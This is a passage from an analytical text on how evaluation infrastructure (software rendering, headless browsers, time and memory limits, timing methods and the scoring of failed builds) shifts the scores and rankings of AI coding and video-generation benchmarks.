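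The pixel accuracy required depends on how the image will be used. *Pixels or Code?* uses a vision model to judge images that are at most 1,568 pixels on their longest side, so large diagrams are shrunk first. Faint coloured edges on letters are unlikely to change the model's judgement, but a substitute font that moves half the page or an animation captured at the wrong moment easily could.

### CodingVBench and the cost of software rendering

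Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodingVBench*, used a software rasteriser on a much larger scale. They needed many videos made from code, mainly to test automated judges of video. Four models wrote animated HTML scenes for 944 prompts, with several attempts at each. Headless Chromium drew five seconds of each scene with SwiftShader, at 1280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames per second. The renderer requested each frame by its time in the scene, and the same time always produced the same frame.

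The four models should have produced 24,880 videos, and 983 of them (4.0%) were missing:

| Cause | Missing videos | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error, or a name that clashes with one of the browser's own | 493 | 50.2% |
| Rendering on the processor took too long | 172 | 17.5% |
| Invalid colour value in a gradient | 150 | 15.3% |
| Other rendering errors | 168 | 17.1% |

The 493 syntax errors and name clashes are mistakes in the code. For example, browsers already use the name `top` for the outermost window, so they reject an entire ordinary script if it contains `const top = 40` at the outer level. A canvas gradient also causes an error if one of its colours has five hexadecimal digits instead of six. Such code would fail on a user's computer too, so it is fair to count these failures against the model.

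The 172 timeouts are harder to judge. Of the scenes that timed out, 93% applied a blur filter in every frame, compared with 32% of Zhu and colleagues' control scenes. A blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. Even an efficient version that works in two passes, first across and then down, reads 82 values per pixel for a blur that extends 20 pixels in each direction. A frame has 921,600 pixels, so one blur takes about 76 million reads per frame, and the video has 120 frames. A processor can work on far fewer pixels at once than a graphics card can.

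Software rendering gives repeatable pictures, but it is slow, so a scene that times out on the server might run smoothly on a user's laptop. A model that often uses glow, shadows and 3D effects would then lose points because of the evaluator's hardware. The frequent three.js timeouts in VibeVideoBench may have had the same cause.

The objection is plausible, but CodingVBench does not show how many scenes it applies to and reports no second attempt on a graphics card. Scenes with blur may also be more complex in other ways, and the 32% figure for the controls suggests that blur does not always cause a timeout.

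The timeouts affect 0.7% of all planned videos and at most 2.8% of any one model's. That could still matter in a close comparison. With missing videos counted as zero, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 78.6 and GPT-6 Astra 77.3. By a rough calculation, GPT-6 Astra would have tied if about 100 of its 391 missing videos had played and scored as well as its others.

Seek-based rendering makes the problem easier to fix. A frame looks the same whether it takes three milliseconds or three seconds to draw, so a model loses points for slow rendering only when its scene exceeds the time limit. The evaluator can therefore render the timed-out scenes again, with more time or on a graphics card, and check whether the ranking changes.

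However, giving every scene more time could greatly increase the total rendering time. Among the scenes that did render, the slowest 5% took between 42% and 53% of the total, depending on the model. On average, each of these slow scenes took about 14 to 21 times as long as one of the others.

The evaluator can also let the models run their code and revise it, so that a model that sees a timeout can, for example, remove a blur that is slow to render. In a smaller test with 110 prompts, agents that could do this delivered all 750 videos requested. They used three.js or Blender instead of plain HTML and took between three and 30 times as long, so the test does not isolate the effect of feedback.

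Software rendering is sometimes faster. On a server with an Nvidia graphics card, Shen and Lu rendered a 29-second film in 15.5 seconds with the browser's graphics process on and in 9.1 seconds with it off. The processor drew the 2D graphics in both cases. Switching the graphics process off saved time by avoiding Nvidia's driver, which can make browser processes wait for each other. The difference was larger when three renders ran at once, so a benchmark that renders many simple 2D pages in parallel may run faster without the card.

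Seek-based rendering can also make heavy scenes look smoother than they would to a user. A user's laptop might draw only five frames per second of a demanding page, so the animation stutters. The evaluator's video of the same page still plays smoothly at 24 frames per second, because the renderer waited for each frame. This is fine if the task is to deliver a video file, since the user will never run the code. For a game or a website, the evaluator also needs to measure how fast the page runs on realistic hardware.

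### Headless mode and ordinary browsers

Grewal and colleagues warn that headless mode can also introduce its own rendering quirks, although they take this from an earlier source and did not measure the effect. They used headless mode because their automation tool, Selenium, could not capture full pages in Chrome without it. They also found that browsers differ in details such as scrollbars, which can take up space and narrow the rest of the page.

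A result from Chromium may not hold in other browsers. In Grewal and colleagues' data, 243 of the 1,052 websites looked different in Firefox and Chrome. The rate for ordinary web pages can't be estimated from this figure, because the sites came from reports of compatibility problems, some of which had probably been fixed by the time of the test. But the data confirm that a page can work in one major browser and have visible faults in another. Using a single browser makes captures easier to compare. In a larger set of sites, the team could compare 998 pairs of screenshots from two versions of Firefox, but only 818 pairs from Firefox and Chrome.

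If headless mode changes every page in the same way, the ranking of the models should stay about the same. The ranking could change if headless mode renders a technique differently and one model uses that technique more often than the others. Repeating the headless captures will not reveal this, because the same difference will appear every time. The evaluator can look for it by opening a random sample of each model's pages in a normal browser window, on a computer with a graphics card, and comparing them with the headless captures. Pages that came out blank or timed out are worth checking separately, since a random sample may contain very few of them.

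## Time, memory and processor limits

A run can also hit the evaluator's limits at stages other than rendering. Some limits are necessary, because generated code can loop forever or fill a server's memory, and a benchmark with thousands of runs has to finish. But limits also affect which solutions can succeed. A model can fail with a sound approach because its code briefly needed 2.1 GB of memory when the evaluator allowed 2 GB, or because its provider's servers were slow during the run.

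### Limits at each stage

A run can have a separate time limit at each stage:

| Stage | What uses the time | What can use it up besides a mistake by the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's work | Generating text, running commands, waiting for results | Slow responses from the model's provider |
| The build | Installing packages, compiling | A slow download or a busy disk |
| Rendering | Loading the page, drawing frames | A server without a graphics card |
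| The verifier | Starting the project, running the tests | Other jobs on the same server |

The time limit on the model's work is the hardest limit to interpret. Suppose a model needs 60,000 tokens to solve a task and has 15 minutes. At 100 tokens per second, it finishes in 10 minutes. At 50 tokens per second, it would need 20 minutes to write the same answer, so it fails. When an agent builds and tests its own project, a slow build also uses up its time.

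Benchmarks differ in how they treat a run that reaches this limit. Terminal-Bench grades whatever the agent has left in the container, and Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of timed-out trials passed. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data science tasks, marks a run as a time-out even if the agent has already saved a submission. An agent that saves a good answer early and keeps trying to improve it until time runs out could therefore pass under the first rule but fail under the second.

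The verifier runs after the model has finished, so the evaluator has to set a time limit long enough for correct work to be checked. In *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), models write machine-checked proofs about low-level code. Each problem has its own limit, between two minutes and three hours, based on how long the original human-written proof took to check in the same grading program. This works best when a model's proof takes about as long to check as the human one, because a valid proof that is much slower can still time out.

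Memory and processor limits apply during all of these stages. A program that exceeds its memory limit normally stops at once, while one that reaches its processor limit runs more slowly. A tight processor limit therefore has much the same effect as a shorter time limit.

### Guaranteed memory and the kill threshold

Containers have two memory settings, which are easy to confuse. In Kubernetes, a common system for running containers on many servers, they look like this:

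```yaml
resources:
  requests:
    memory: "2Gi"   # reserved for this container
  limits:
    memory: "2Gi"   # kill threshold
```

A container's memory request is the amount the server reserves for it. Its memory limit is the amount above which the system kills the container, or at least the program inside it that used too much. Here both are 2 GB. If an agent's project usually needs 1.6 GB but reaches 2.1 GB for a second while compiling a large file, the system kills the compiler, even if the server has 100 GB free. With a 6 GB limit, the build would have finished.

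Reserving 6 GB for every container would limit a 96 GB server to 16 containers instead of 48. Separate settings for reserved and maximum memory allow short peaks while keeping room for all 48, because the containers rarely all peak at the same moment.

The number of processors can also affect how much memory a build uses, because many build tools start one job for each processor they detect, and each job needs its own memory. In a Terminal-Bench task called caffe-cifar-10, parallel builds ran out of memory until Z.ai reduced the number of processors visible to the build.

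A Linux program that the system has killed for using too much memory usually reports exit code 137. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make existing programs faster, keeps such a run in its results if the agent caused the kill, and the verifier scores the final submission as usual. Keeping the run is reasonable when the agent has used far too much memory, but harder to defend when the two settings are equal and the program exceeded the limit by 5% for a second.

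### Anthropic's memory experiment

In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Gian Segato explains that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. Terminal-Bench specifies memory and processors for each task, and Anthropic's system had used those figures both as the guaranteed amount and as the limit at which a container was killed. The official leaderboard's container provider lets containers exceed the specification temporarily.

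Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Segato gives error rates for three of them:

| Ceiling | Runs with infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Less than 2 points apart, within noise (p = 0.40) |
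| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the resource limits to as much as three times the specification prevented crashes but hardly changed the score. The error rate fell by 3.7 points, so the success rate would have risen by about as much if all the runs that no longer crashed had passed. According to Segato, most of them would have failed anyway because the agent was not on the way to a correct solution when it ran out of memory.

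Above three times the specification, the error rate fell by another 1.6 points and the success rate rose by almost 4, so at least two points of the gain must have come from runs that had not crashed before. The higher memory limit made the benchmark easier because agents could install large packages, start resource-intensive programs and run heavy test suites.

A memory limit can favour one strategy over another. In a task called bn-fit-modify, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python data science libraries, including pandas and scikit-learn. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any code for the task. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory,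 so they have an advantage under a tight limit but not under a generous one.

Both strategies are reasonable. Most programmers would probably install the libraries on an ordinary laptop, but the leaner program would be better on a small device. A failure here doesn't mean that the model can't fit a Bayesian network. Running out of memory is a mistake if the agent knew the limit, but otherwise the agent may just have followed a habit that didn't suit the machine.

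Anthropic also tested SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. With 227 problems and ten attempts at each, the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline. Segato gives no significance test for this difference. By a rough calculation, its standard error is at most 1.5 points, so chance could explain much of it, although scores rose at every step. The result is safer to read as a sign that memory matters little on SWE-bench than as a precise estimate of the effect.

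The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They ran 13 closed models from several companies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times with its memory and time limits and five times without. Removing the limits raised the success rate by roughly 5 to 10%. They lifted both limits together, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed. They also note that Qwen's published scores came from runs without the limits, whereas other providers kept to them. Comparing those scores directly gives Qwen an advantage that may be larger than the gap between two neighbouring models.

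### The time-limit experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.1

Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, then examined how time limits affected scores on the new version. More than half of all failed trials timed out. The share ranged from 18% of failures with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code.

These percentages don't show that Claude Code is slow, because each harness ran a different set of models and the share also depends on how many trials failed for other reasons. For example, an agent that runs out of time in seven of its ten failed trials has a share of 70%. An agent that runs out of time in nine of its 50 failed trials has a share of only 18%, although it ran out of time more often. Buchanan and colleagues also left out trials that ended in infrastructure errors, about 27% of the original total.

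More informative is what happened when they gave agents up to 32 times the normal limit. Agents could stop whenever they had finished, so they did not have to use the extra time. Two comparisons involved the same model in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Terminus-2, a simple harness that Terminal-Bench provides for all models:

| Model | Codex's lead with the normal limit | Codex's lead with 32 times the limit |
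|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | About 20 points | Almost none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | About 30 points | About 5 points |

The longer runs suggest that Codex mostly helps GPT 5.4 finish sooner, although the results under the normal time limit alone could have been read as showing that it helps the model solve harder problems. An evaluator who runs GPT 5.4 in Terminus-2 and a competitor in a faster harness could therefore find a 20-point gap between two equally capable models.

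The smaller open models, such as Qwen 3.5 9B, improved as the time limit grew but levelled off below the stronger models. Few trials of the non-Qwen models still timed out at the longest limit, so most of their remaining failures had other causes. A time-out at the normal limit therefore doesn't prove that the agent would have succeeded with a little more time.

The extra time also changed which agents looked efficient. GLM 5.1 in Claude Code solved many tasks in much less time than the other agents in this part of the study. GPT 5.4 in Terminus-2 also eventually solved a large share, but needed more tokens. A single score at the normal time limit combines how many tasks an agent can solve with how quickly it solves them.

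### When the limit matters without being reached

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) found in *OWE-Bench* that a time limit can do harm even if no run reaches it. Their benchmark has 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with limits between four and 18 hours. There is no pass mark, so agents have to decide when to stop.

In one test, Claude Opus 5.5 was told that it had either four or eight hours. With eight, it scored 14.3 points higher on the aircraft task and 7.1 points higher on a task about forecasting storm surges. No run reached its limit, and most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours (38 of 48 on one task and 40 of 48 on the other). Opus checked the deadline early and planned its work around it. On the aircraft task, it often stopped after about an hour when it believed it had four. GLM-5.3, by contrast, scored the same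 on the aircraft task whether it had eight hours or 16.

The time limit also affected how the models ranked. Cole and colleagues ran six models with limits from 1/128 of the normal time to the full time. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by five to seven points at every limit up to an eighth of the normal time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable 5.2 led by ten points at the full limit. GPT-6 Astra used nearly all the time it had, whereas Fable 5.2 stopped after 82% to 88% of it, even when the limit was very short.

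Which model is better at these tasks therefore depends on how much time is available. An engineer who wants a result within the hour might prefer GPT-6 Astra, and one who can leave an agent running overnight might prefer Fable 5.2. A benchmark with a single time limit would have shown only one of these results. *TML-Bench* uses limits of four, ten and 20 minutes because making a quick first version and improving it over several rounds are different abilities.

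### Rules for choosing a limit

Benchmark makers have used several rules:

| Rule | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier need | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | An agent may need far more than a finished solution does |
| A ceiling high enough to prevent crashes but too low to change the score noticeably | Anthropic's recommendation | It takes many runs to detect a change in the score |
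| The same long time limit for every task | Terminal-Bench 4.0, with eight hours | Long runs are expensive, and the score reveals little about speed |

Buchanan and colleagues meant the 1.5 rule as a minimum. It ensures that a known correct solution fits within the limits, with some room for a slow server, and otherwise keeps them close to what the task's author intended. Tuning every limit separately would have required many more runs and more decisions by the maintainers. The changes covered nine tasks: memory in seven, time in four and processors in two. Three of the nine had no other changes, and their average pass rates rose from 75.0% to 86.7%, from 15.0% to 18.3% and from 8.3% to 10.0%.

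We cannot use the rule to work out how long an agent needs. A reference solution is a finished script, so its running time excludes the time an agent may spend reading the files, trying ideas that fail and looking for bugs. If the script runs in two minutes, the rule requires only three, which may be far too short for an agent that has to work out the solution first. The memory limit may also be too low if the agent's approach uses more memory than the author's, as in bn-fit-modify.

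Under Anthropic's rule, the evaluator sets the kill threshold separately from the guaranteed amount of resources, then raises the threshold until agents' runs mostly stop crashing. Scores at the guaranteed amount and at the threshold should differ by no more than chance would explain. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the specification met this condition.

However, whether a change is "within noise" depends on the number of runs. With one run of 89 tasks at each setting and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 7.5 points. The six-point gain from removing the cap would then look like noise, and the evaluator could wrongly conclude that even an unlimited setting leaves the benchmark unchanged. A better rule would state the largest acceptable change, such as one point, and require enough runs to rule out anything bigger. The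 evaluator should also repeat the test with several models, because a limit that doesn't affect one model may block another's usual approach.

Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method for version 4.0, and Segato ran the tests. The maintainers gave the tasks plenty of resources and then looked for a setting that did not affect the results. They chose an eight-hour time limit for every task, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 was an exception and sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum length of a single response. It used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows longer responses, so some of these failures might have been avoidable.

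The long limit seems the best of the three for comparing what models can do, because it removes most accidental failures and doesn't depend on how quickly the task's author solved the problem. It uses a tolerable amount of server time when most agents stop early, though a program that hangs can occupy a server for the full eight hours. The 1.5 rule is still a useful check, since no limit should be so tight that a known solution barely fits.

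An evaluator can also use old runs to find out whether a limit is longer than necessary. *AlphaDiana* (2026) rescored recorded attempts at reasoning problems under 17 shorter limits, counting correct answers that arrived after each limit as failures. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, agent system and benchmark, at least one shorter limit kept 99% or more of the original accuracy. This method can save computing time without requiring new runs, but it assumes that agents would have worked the same way under the shorter limit. That assumption can be badly wrong for a model like Opus 5.5, which plans around its deadline.

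### Whether speed should count

Developers have good reason to prefer a model that makes a small fix in five minutes to one that takes 40. Finding a short route to the answer is also a skill, and a time limit can reward it. On this view, a benchmark that removes time-outs no longer measures part of what it should.

Elapsed time depends on much more than the model's skill. Anthropic's staff noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model responds more slowly when it's busy, although they have not measured the effect properly. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, did not compare working times between models because their servers ran some models much more slowly than others; Kimi-K2.7 needed up to 32 hours for the same number of tokens. A company can also make a model faster by buying more hardware, without making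 it any better at programming.

Limiting tokens instead of minutes avoids this problem, but providers divide text into tokens differently and do not all count a model's private reasoning in the same way. *Accelerate Bench* therefore treats its token counts as a record of use, not as a measure of computation that can be compared across models.

A time limit is also a crude way to measure speed. Under a 15-minute limit, runs of two and 14 minutes count the same, while a run one second over may count as a complete failure. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents that operate a desktop computer, instead scores speed separately. It leaves preparation and verification out of the measured time, but the times still depend on how fast the provider's servers were that day. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), which tests agents on app development, therefore compares times only within one environment. It also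 interprets them alongside the share of tasks completed, because an agent that gives up early looks fast.

Speed should therefore count when the claim is about a product, such as which coding agent is more useful this month. The evaluator can then choose a deadline that real users have, and should report the date and provider. When the claim is about what a model can do, it makes more sense to set a generous time limit and report the time and cost next to the score.

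The case for a strict memory limit is stronger. Memory use in the container depends mostly on the agent's choices, and a slow provider doesn't increase it. If the task states the limit and leaves room for short peaks, staying below it is a fair test of skill. On a task like bn-fit-modify, the agent would then have a reason to choose the solution that uses less memory.

### Benchmarks that score running time

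Some benchmarks use a program's speed as its score. *EFFIBENCH* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024), an early example, has 1,000 problems from the programming site LeetCode, each with a fast human-written solution. The evaluator stops any program after ten seconds and compares the running time and memory use of correct answers with those of the human solution. On average, GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long as the human solutions.

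Average efficiency is calculated only from correct answers, so a weak model can look efficient if it solves only the easy problems, where a fast solution is easy to find. The measured times changed with the machine, but Huang and colleagues found that the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable.

Later benchmarks use real projects. The agent receives a repository and a slow operation, which it must make faster without breaking anything. The result is usually compared with a reference patch, the change the project's own developers made to speed up the code. This comparison works only if the reference patch reliably makes the original code faster.

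Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested this for all 740 tasks in three such benchmarks. They ran each reference patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine. All the machines had 64 virtual processors and 256 GB of memory, but they used different generations of Intel and AMD processors. For each task, they checked whether the patched program was faster than the original in all 12 runs, and whether it still met the rule the benchmark's makers had used to select the task.

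| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster in all 12 runs | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 runs | Median change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 | −54.2% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.0% |

Of the 740 tasks, 461 (62%) survived the stricter check. SWE-Perf did worst because its reference patches barely changed the running time, so even a small variation could hide the improvement. Its timings varied by 1.4 percentage points in a typical task, less than in the other two benchmarks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the patches had little effect because SWE-Perf times existing unit tests, which may not put much load on the improved code. Giving the program more work to do would help more than running each test more often.

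GSO's result is probably better than it looks. Its patches usually cut the running time by half, but its rule generally requires every selected test to run at least 1.2 times as fast, and a task had to pass 12 times in a row. A patch that meets the rule 95% of the time would pass 12 independent runs only 54% of the time. Most of the GSO tasks that failed the check still have a reference patch that is faster than the original code on every machine. An evaluator could keep these tasks to measure whether agents speed up the program at all, but shouldn't rely on the exact threshold.

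The audit covered reference patches, so it does not show how models' own patches would rank on different machines. But it shows how much the ranking depends on how a benchmark turns speeds into a score. Eight public submissions appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, which rank nine of the 28 pairs differently. GPT-5 is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

The tasks differ, but so do the formulas. GSO counts how often a submission is at least as fast as the reference patch. SWE-fficiency divides the submission's speedup by that of the reference patch and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, which gives very low values a large weight. The lowest ratio it allows is 0.001. If a submission matched the reference on 497 tasks and scored 0.001 on the last one, its total would be

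498 / (497 × 1 + 1/0.001) = 498 / 1,497 = 0.33

instead of 1. In practice, the ten worst tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in each submission's score. When Chen and colleagues raised the minimum ratio to 0.5, six of the eight submissions changed places. A heavy penalty makes sense for someone who can't risk a severe slowdown, but readers could easily mistake the result for average performance.

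Benchmarks of smaller programs have a similar problem with the standards they measure against. According to *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026), only 94 of 1,538 solutions labelled as fast by benchmarks were significantly faster than the ordinary solution under the benchmarks' own tests.

HPCAgent-Bench, which has 722 small numerical programs, times code more carefully. The evaluator runs the original program and the model's version once to warm up, then times both repeatedly on several inputs. For each input, it calculates the speedup by dividing the original's median time by the new version's. A statistical test checks whether one set of times tends to be lower than the other. If the difference could easily be chance (p of 0.1 or more), the two versions count as equally fast and the speedup is set to 1. The task's score is the geometric mean of the speedups over the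 inputs. Speedups of 3, 3, 1 and 1, for example, give a score of 1.73, the fourth root of 9.

The inputs must change between timings, because a program can otherwise store its answer and return it without repeating the computation. When Budanaz and colleagues kept the inputs fixed as a test, one model's program appeared to be 5,309 times as fast as the original, but it was 20 times as fast on new inputs. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), which compared seven combinations of model and harness, also warns that large speedups can come from shortcuts or measurement errors.

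Budanaz and colleagues then timed the models' programs on a second machine with different processors and a different graphics card. They left out programs written for features of the first machine, including 29% of the C programs. Of the rest, between 93% and 99% still gave correct results, depending on the language. The programs ranked similarly by speedup on both machines, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.96. The size of the speedups changed more than the ranking, and speedups in C were 1.6 times as large on the second machine. A figure such as "five times faster" therefore needs to be reported with the hardware used.

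Careful timing can measure one program's speed accurately, but the same model may write a very different program on its next attempt. When Qwen3.8-27B worked on one task 20 times with its usual settings, its programs ran at between half and 100 times the original speed. *Accelerate Bench* and *PERFOPT-Bench* report a single run for each agent and task, so a large difference between two agents on one task could come from a lucky choice of algorithm.

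## How failed builds and runs enter the score

A project that exceeds a limit, crashes or never builds leaves no page or video to judge. If a benchmark only counts passes, the project fails, but if it grades quality on a scale, the evaluator has to decide how to score the missing result. This decision can change which model comes first.

| What the evaluator does with a failure | Question that the average then answers |
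|---|---|
| Scores it zero | What does one attempt deliver on average, if a failure is worth nothing? |
| Gives it the lowest score on the scale | What does one attempt deliver, if a failure is as bad as the worst result that runs? |
| Leaves it out | How good are the results that run? |
| Asks the model to start again | How good a result can someone get by asking more than once? |
| Shows the model the error and lets it repair the code | How good a result can someone get by working on the code with the model? |

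These questions matter to different people. A company that generates thousands of videos overnight without checking them needs to know what the model produces in one attempt. A designer who can paste an error message back into the chat cares more about the result after a repair.

### The Code2Video-Compass benchmark

Code2Video-Compass, the video benchmark by Chen and colleagues, reports enough detail to compare several of these options. It has 2,104 tasks, including product advertisements, animated charts, title sequences and 3D scenes. In 718 tasks, the model gets only a written description. In the other 1,386, it also gets a picture or a short clip, which it must recreate in code and fit into the right place in the video. Most of the tasks are based on 573 real videos, with one text-only task, one picture task and one clip task per video.

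All 18 models attempted the same 1,054 tasks, about half of the total. These tasks did not differ significantly from the rest in complexity or prompt length. Each model had one call per task, with no feedback and with its provider's default reasoning settings. Models could use ordinary web techniques, such as HTML, canvas drawing and three.js. Remotion rendered every project under the same resource limits.

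Gemini 3.8 Flash rated each video from 1 to 5 on coherence, visual design, motion and engagement, and the quality score is the average of the four ratings. On a sample of 200 videos, these scores had a correlation of 0.783 with those of human raters.

The execution success rate is the share of tasks on which a model's code produced a complete, playable video. It ranged from 0.597 for MiniMax M3 to 0.958 for Claude Opus 5.5. Chen and colleagues count failures as zero because leaving them out could raise the average of a model that fails on difficult tasks.

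### How the order reverses

The average over all tasks is

success rate × average quality of successes + failure rate × value of a failure

With a value of zero, the second part disappears. This gives 0.862 × 4.19 = 3.61 for GPT-6 Astra (the paper has 3.62 because of rounding) and 0.958 × 4.04 = 3.87 for Claude Opus 5.5.

| Model | Success rate | Quality of successes | Average, failures as 0 | Average, failures as 1 |
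|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.958 | 4.04 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.862 | 4.19 | 3.61 | 3.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.870 | 4.15 | 3.61 | 3.74 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0.817 | 4.19 | 3.42 | 3.61 |

Opus has the lowest quality of these four models when its code runs, but the highest average over all tasks because it fails much less often.

The quality scale starts at 1, so a score of zero puts a missing video one point below the worst possible video. This is arguably too harsh, because a missing video is obvious, whereas a user may have to watch a bad one to the end to find out that it is useless. If a failure counts as 1 instead, Opus's lead over Astra shrinks from 0.26 to 0.16 points.

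To find the value f at which the two models would tie, we can set their averages equal:

3.61 + 0.138f = 3.87 + 0.042f

Astra would come first only if a missing video scored more than about 2.7. The playable videos of MiniMax M3, the lowest-ranked model, averaged about 2.6, and it would be strange to score a missing video higher than those. Opus's lead therefore depends on counting failures and on giving each model only one attempt, but not on scoring each failure as zero.

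The zeros also affect measures that seem to have little to do with reliability, such as motion smoothness. Among the videos that rendered, smoothness scores were between 0.987 and 0.993, so they hardly separated the models. With failures included as zeros, the scores range from 0.593 to 0.946 and almost exactly follow the success rates. The overall ranking averages each model's rank on 15 measures. Chen and colleagues left the success rate out of these 15, but the zeros make all of them depend on it. Opus came first on 14 measures, partly because its low failure rate helped it on each one.

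### When each model has its own set of tasks

Cookie-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, records when a project fails to build but does not pass it on to the stages that score functionality and aesthetics. An average of those scores therefore covers a different set of tasks for each model.

Suppose two models attempt seven easy tasks and three hard ones. Model A completes all ten, scoring 4.5 on each easy task and 3.0 on each hard one, for an average of 4.05. Model B scores 4.2 on each easy task, and its three hard projects do not build. If the evaluator leaves those three out, B's average is 4.2 and it ranks above A, even though A scored higher on every task both completed and finished three that B could not.

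The evaluator can avoid this by comparing the models only on tasks where both succeeded. In the example, A would win by 4.5 to 4.2. This shows which model does better work when both succeed, but it leaves out reliability and probably favours easier tasks.

A shared set of tasks also shrinks as more models are added. If failures in Code2Video-Compass were independent, all 18 models would have succeeded together on only about 26 of the 1,054 tasks. The real number is probably higher, since models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, but those tasks would still be a poor sample of the benchmark. Comparing two models at a time keeps many more tasks. Astra and Opus must both have succeeded on at least 82% of the tasks, because their failure rates add up to 18%.

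Astra's videos are probably somewhat better than Opus's on those shared tasks, though perhaps by less than the 0.15 points that the published averages suggest. The averages alone are not enough to confirm this. If Opus succeeded wherever Astra did, and also on another 9.6% of the tasks, the two would tie on the shared tasks only if Opus averaged about 2.7 on the extra ones. That seems unlikely, because Opus averaged 4.04 overall.

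The exclusions matter less in Cookie-Bench because few of the React projects failed to run. If a model averaged 80 with 5% of its projects missing, counting those as zero would lower its average to 76. That could still change the ranking, since second and fourth place in the React setting are only 2.2 points apart.

However, giving these failed projects zeros would also be unfair, because the evaluation software caused most of the failures. Excluding a project makes sense only when the evaluation software broke it. Gemini models, for example, caused 35 of the 37 syntax failures by mishandling backslashes in JavaScript text, so excluding those projects hides a weakness of that model family.

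Another option is to grade the work left by a failed attempt. *AgentLens* (2026) does this for coding agents, which leave a record of their steps even when they don't solve the task. GPT-4o ranked third of eight models for the quality of its successful attempts, but it succeeded only 34.9% of the time. It fell to fourth when the average included its failed attempts. When the score included those attempts but left out the points for success, it stayed third because its failed attempts were comparatively orderly. An evaluator could grade the code from a failed video project in a similar way, but the score would no longer measure video quality.

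### What build feedback could repair

Chen and colleagues also give the main causes of failure for some models. The counts below are calculated from their percentages:

| Model | Failed tasks | Most common cause | Failures with this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 145 | Compilation errors, or missing APIs or packages | 121 (83.4%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | Runtime exceptions | 33 (75.0%) |
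| Qwen3.8-Max | 273 | Missing APIs or packages | 163 (59.7%) |

A compilation error, such as a missing bracket, prevents the project from starting. A missing API is a function that the code calls but the library does not provide. A runtime exception happens while the program is running. In a video, it may not appear until frame 300, when the code tries to move an object it never created.

If the evaluator shows the model only the build output, the model will not see that exception. Build feedback would therefore help Astra much more than Opus. It could reveal at most 121 of Astra's 145 failures and 11 of Opus's 44. Astra's number would be somewhat lower in practice, because some missing APIs cause an error only when the code calls them. Feedback from a full render would give Opus a fairer chance.

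With one round of build feedback, Astra would need to fix 65 of the 121 errors (54%) to overtake Opus's current average, if the repaired videos were as good as its other videos. If Opus also fixed all 11 of its other failures, Astra would need to fix 76 (63%).

Repair rates that high are plausible. *ANVIL* (2026) describes a system that makes teaching videos with Manim. Of 50 programs the system generated, 12 did not run at first. One round of automatic repair fixed nine of them, and the other three needed two or three rounds. In 1D-Bench, about four fifths of GPT-5.2's failed React projects rendered after several rounds of feedback.

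Results on older models also suggest that feedback removes many compilation errors. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, studied programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust, with up to two rounds of feedback after a failure. Missing-import errors disappeared in about 80% of cases and type mismatches in 66%. Runtime errors were harder to fix, and for most kinds, 60% to 75% of the programs still crashed or no longer compiled.

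Those figures exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Nogueira and colleagues count a compilation error as fixed even if the program then crashes for another reason, but they count a runtime error as fixed only if the program runs without crashing. Only 12.4% of the programs with a missing import went on to pass all their tests. For a video benchmark, the share of repaired projects that render would be between 12.4% and 80%, too wide a range to tell whether Astra would overtake Opus.

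Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found less of a contrast. Their models made progress on 15 of 17 compilation errors in Java and 24 of 29 runtime errors in Python, but on only four of 17 runtime errors in Java. Ten of the Java runtime errors came from GPT-4.1 mini, which fixed none of them, and this largely explains the low figure.

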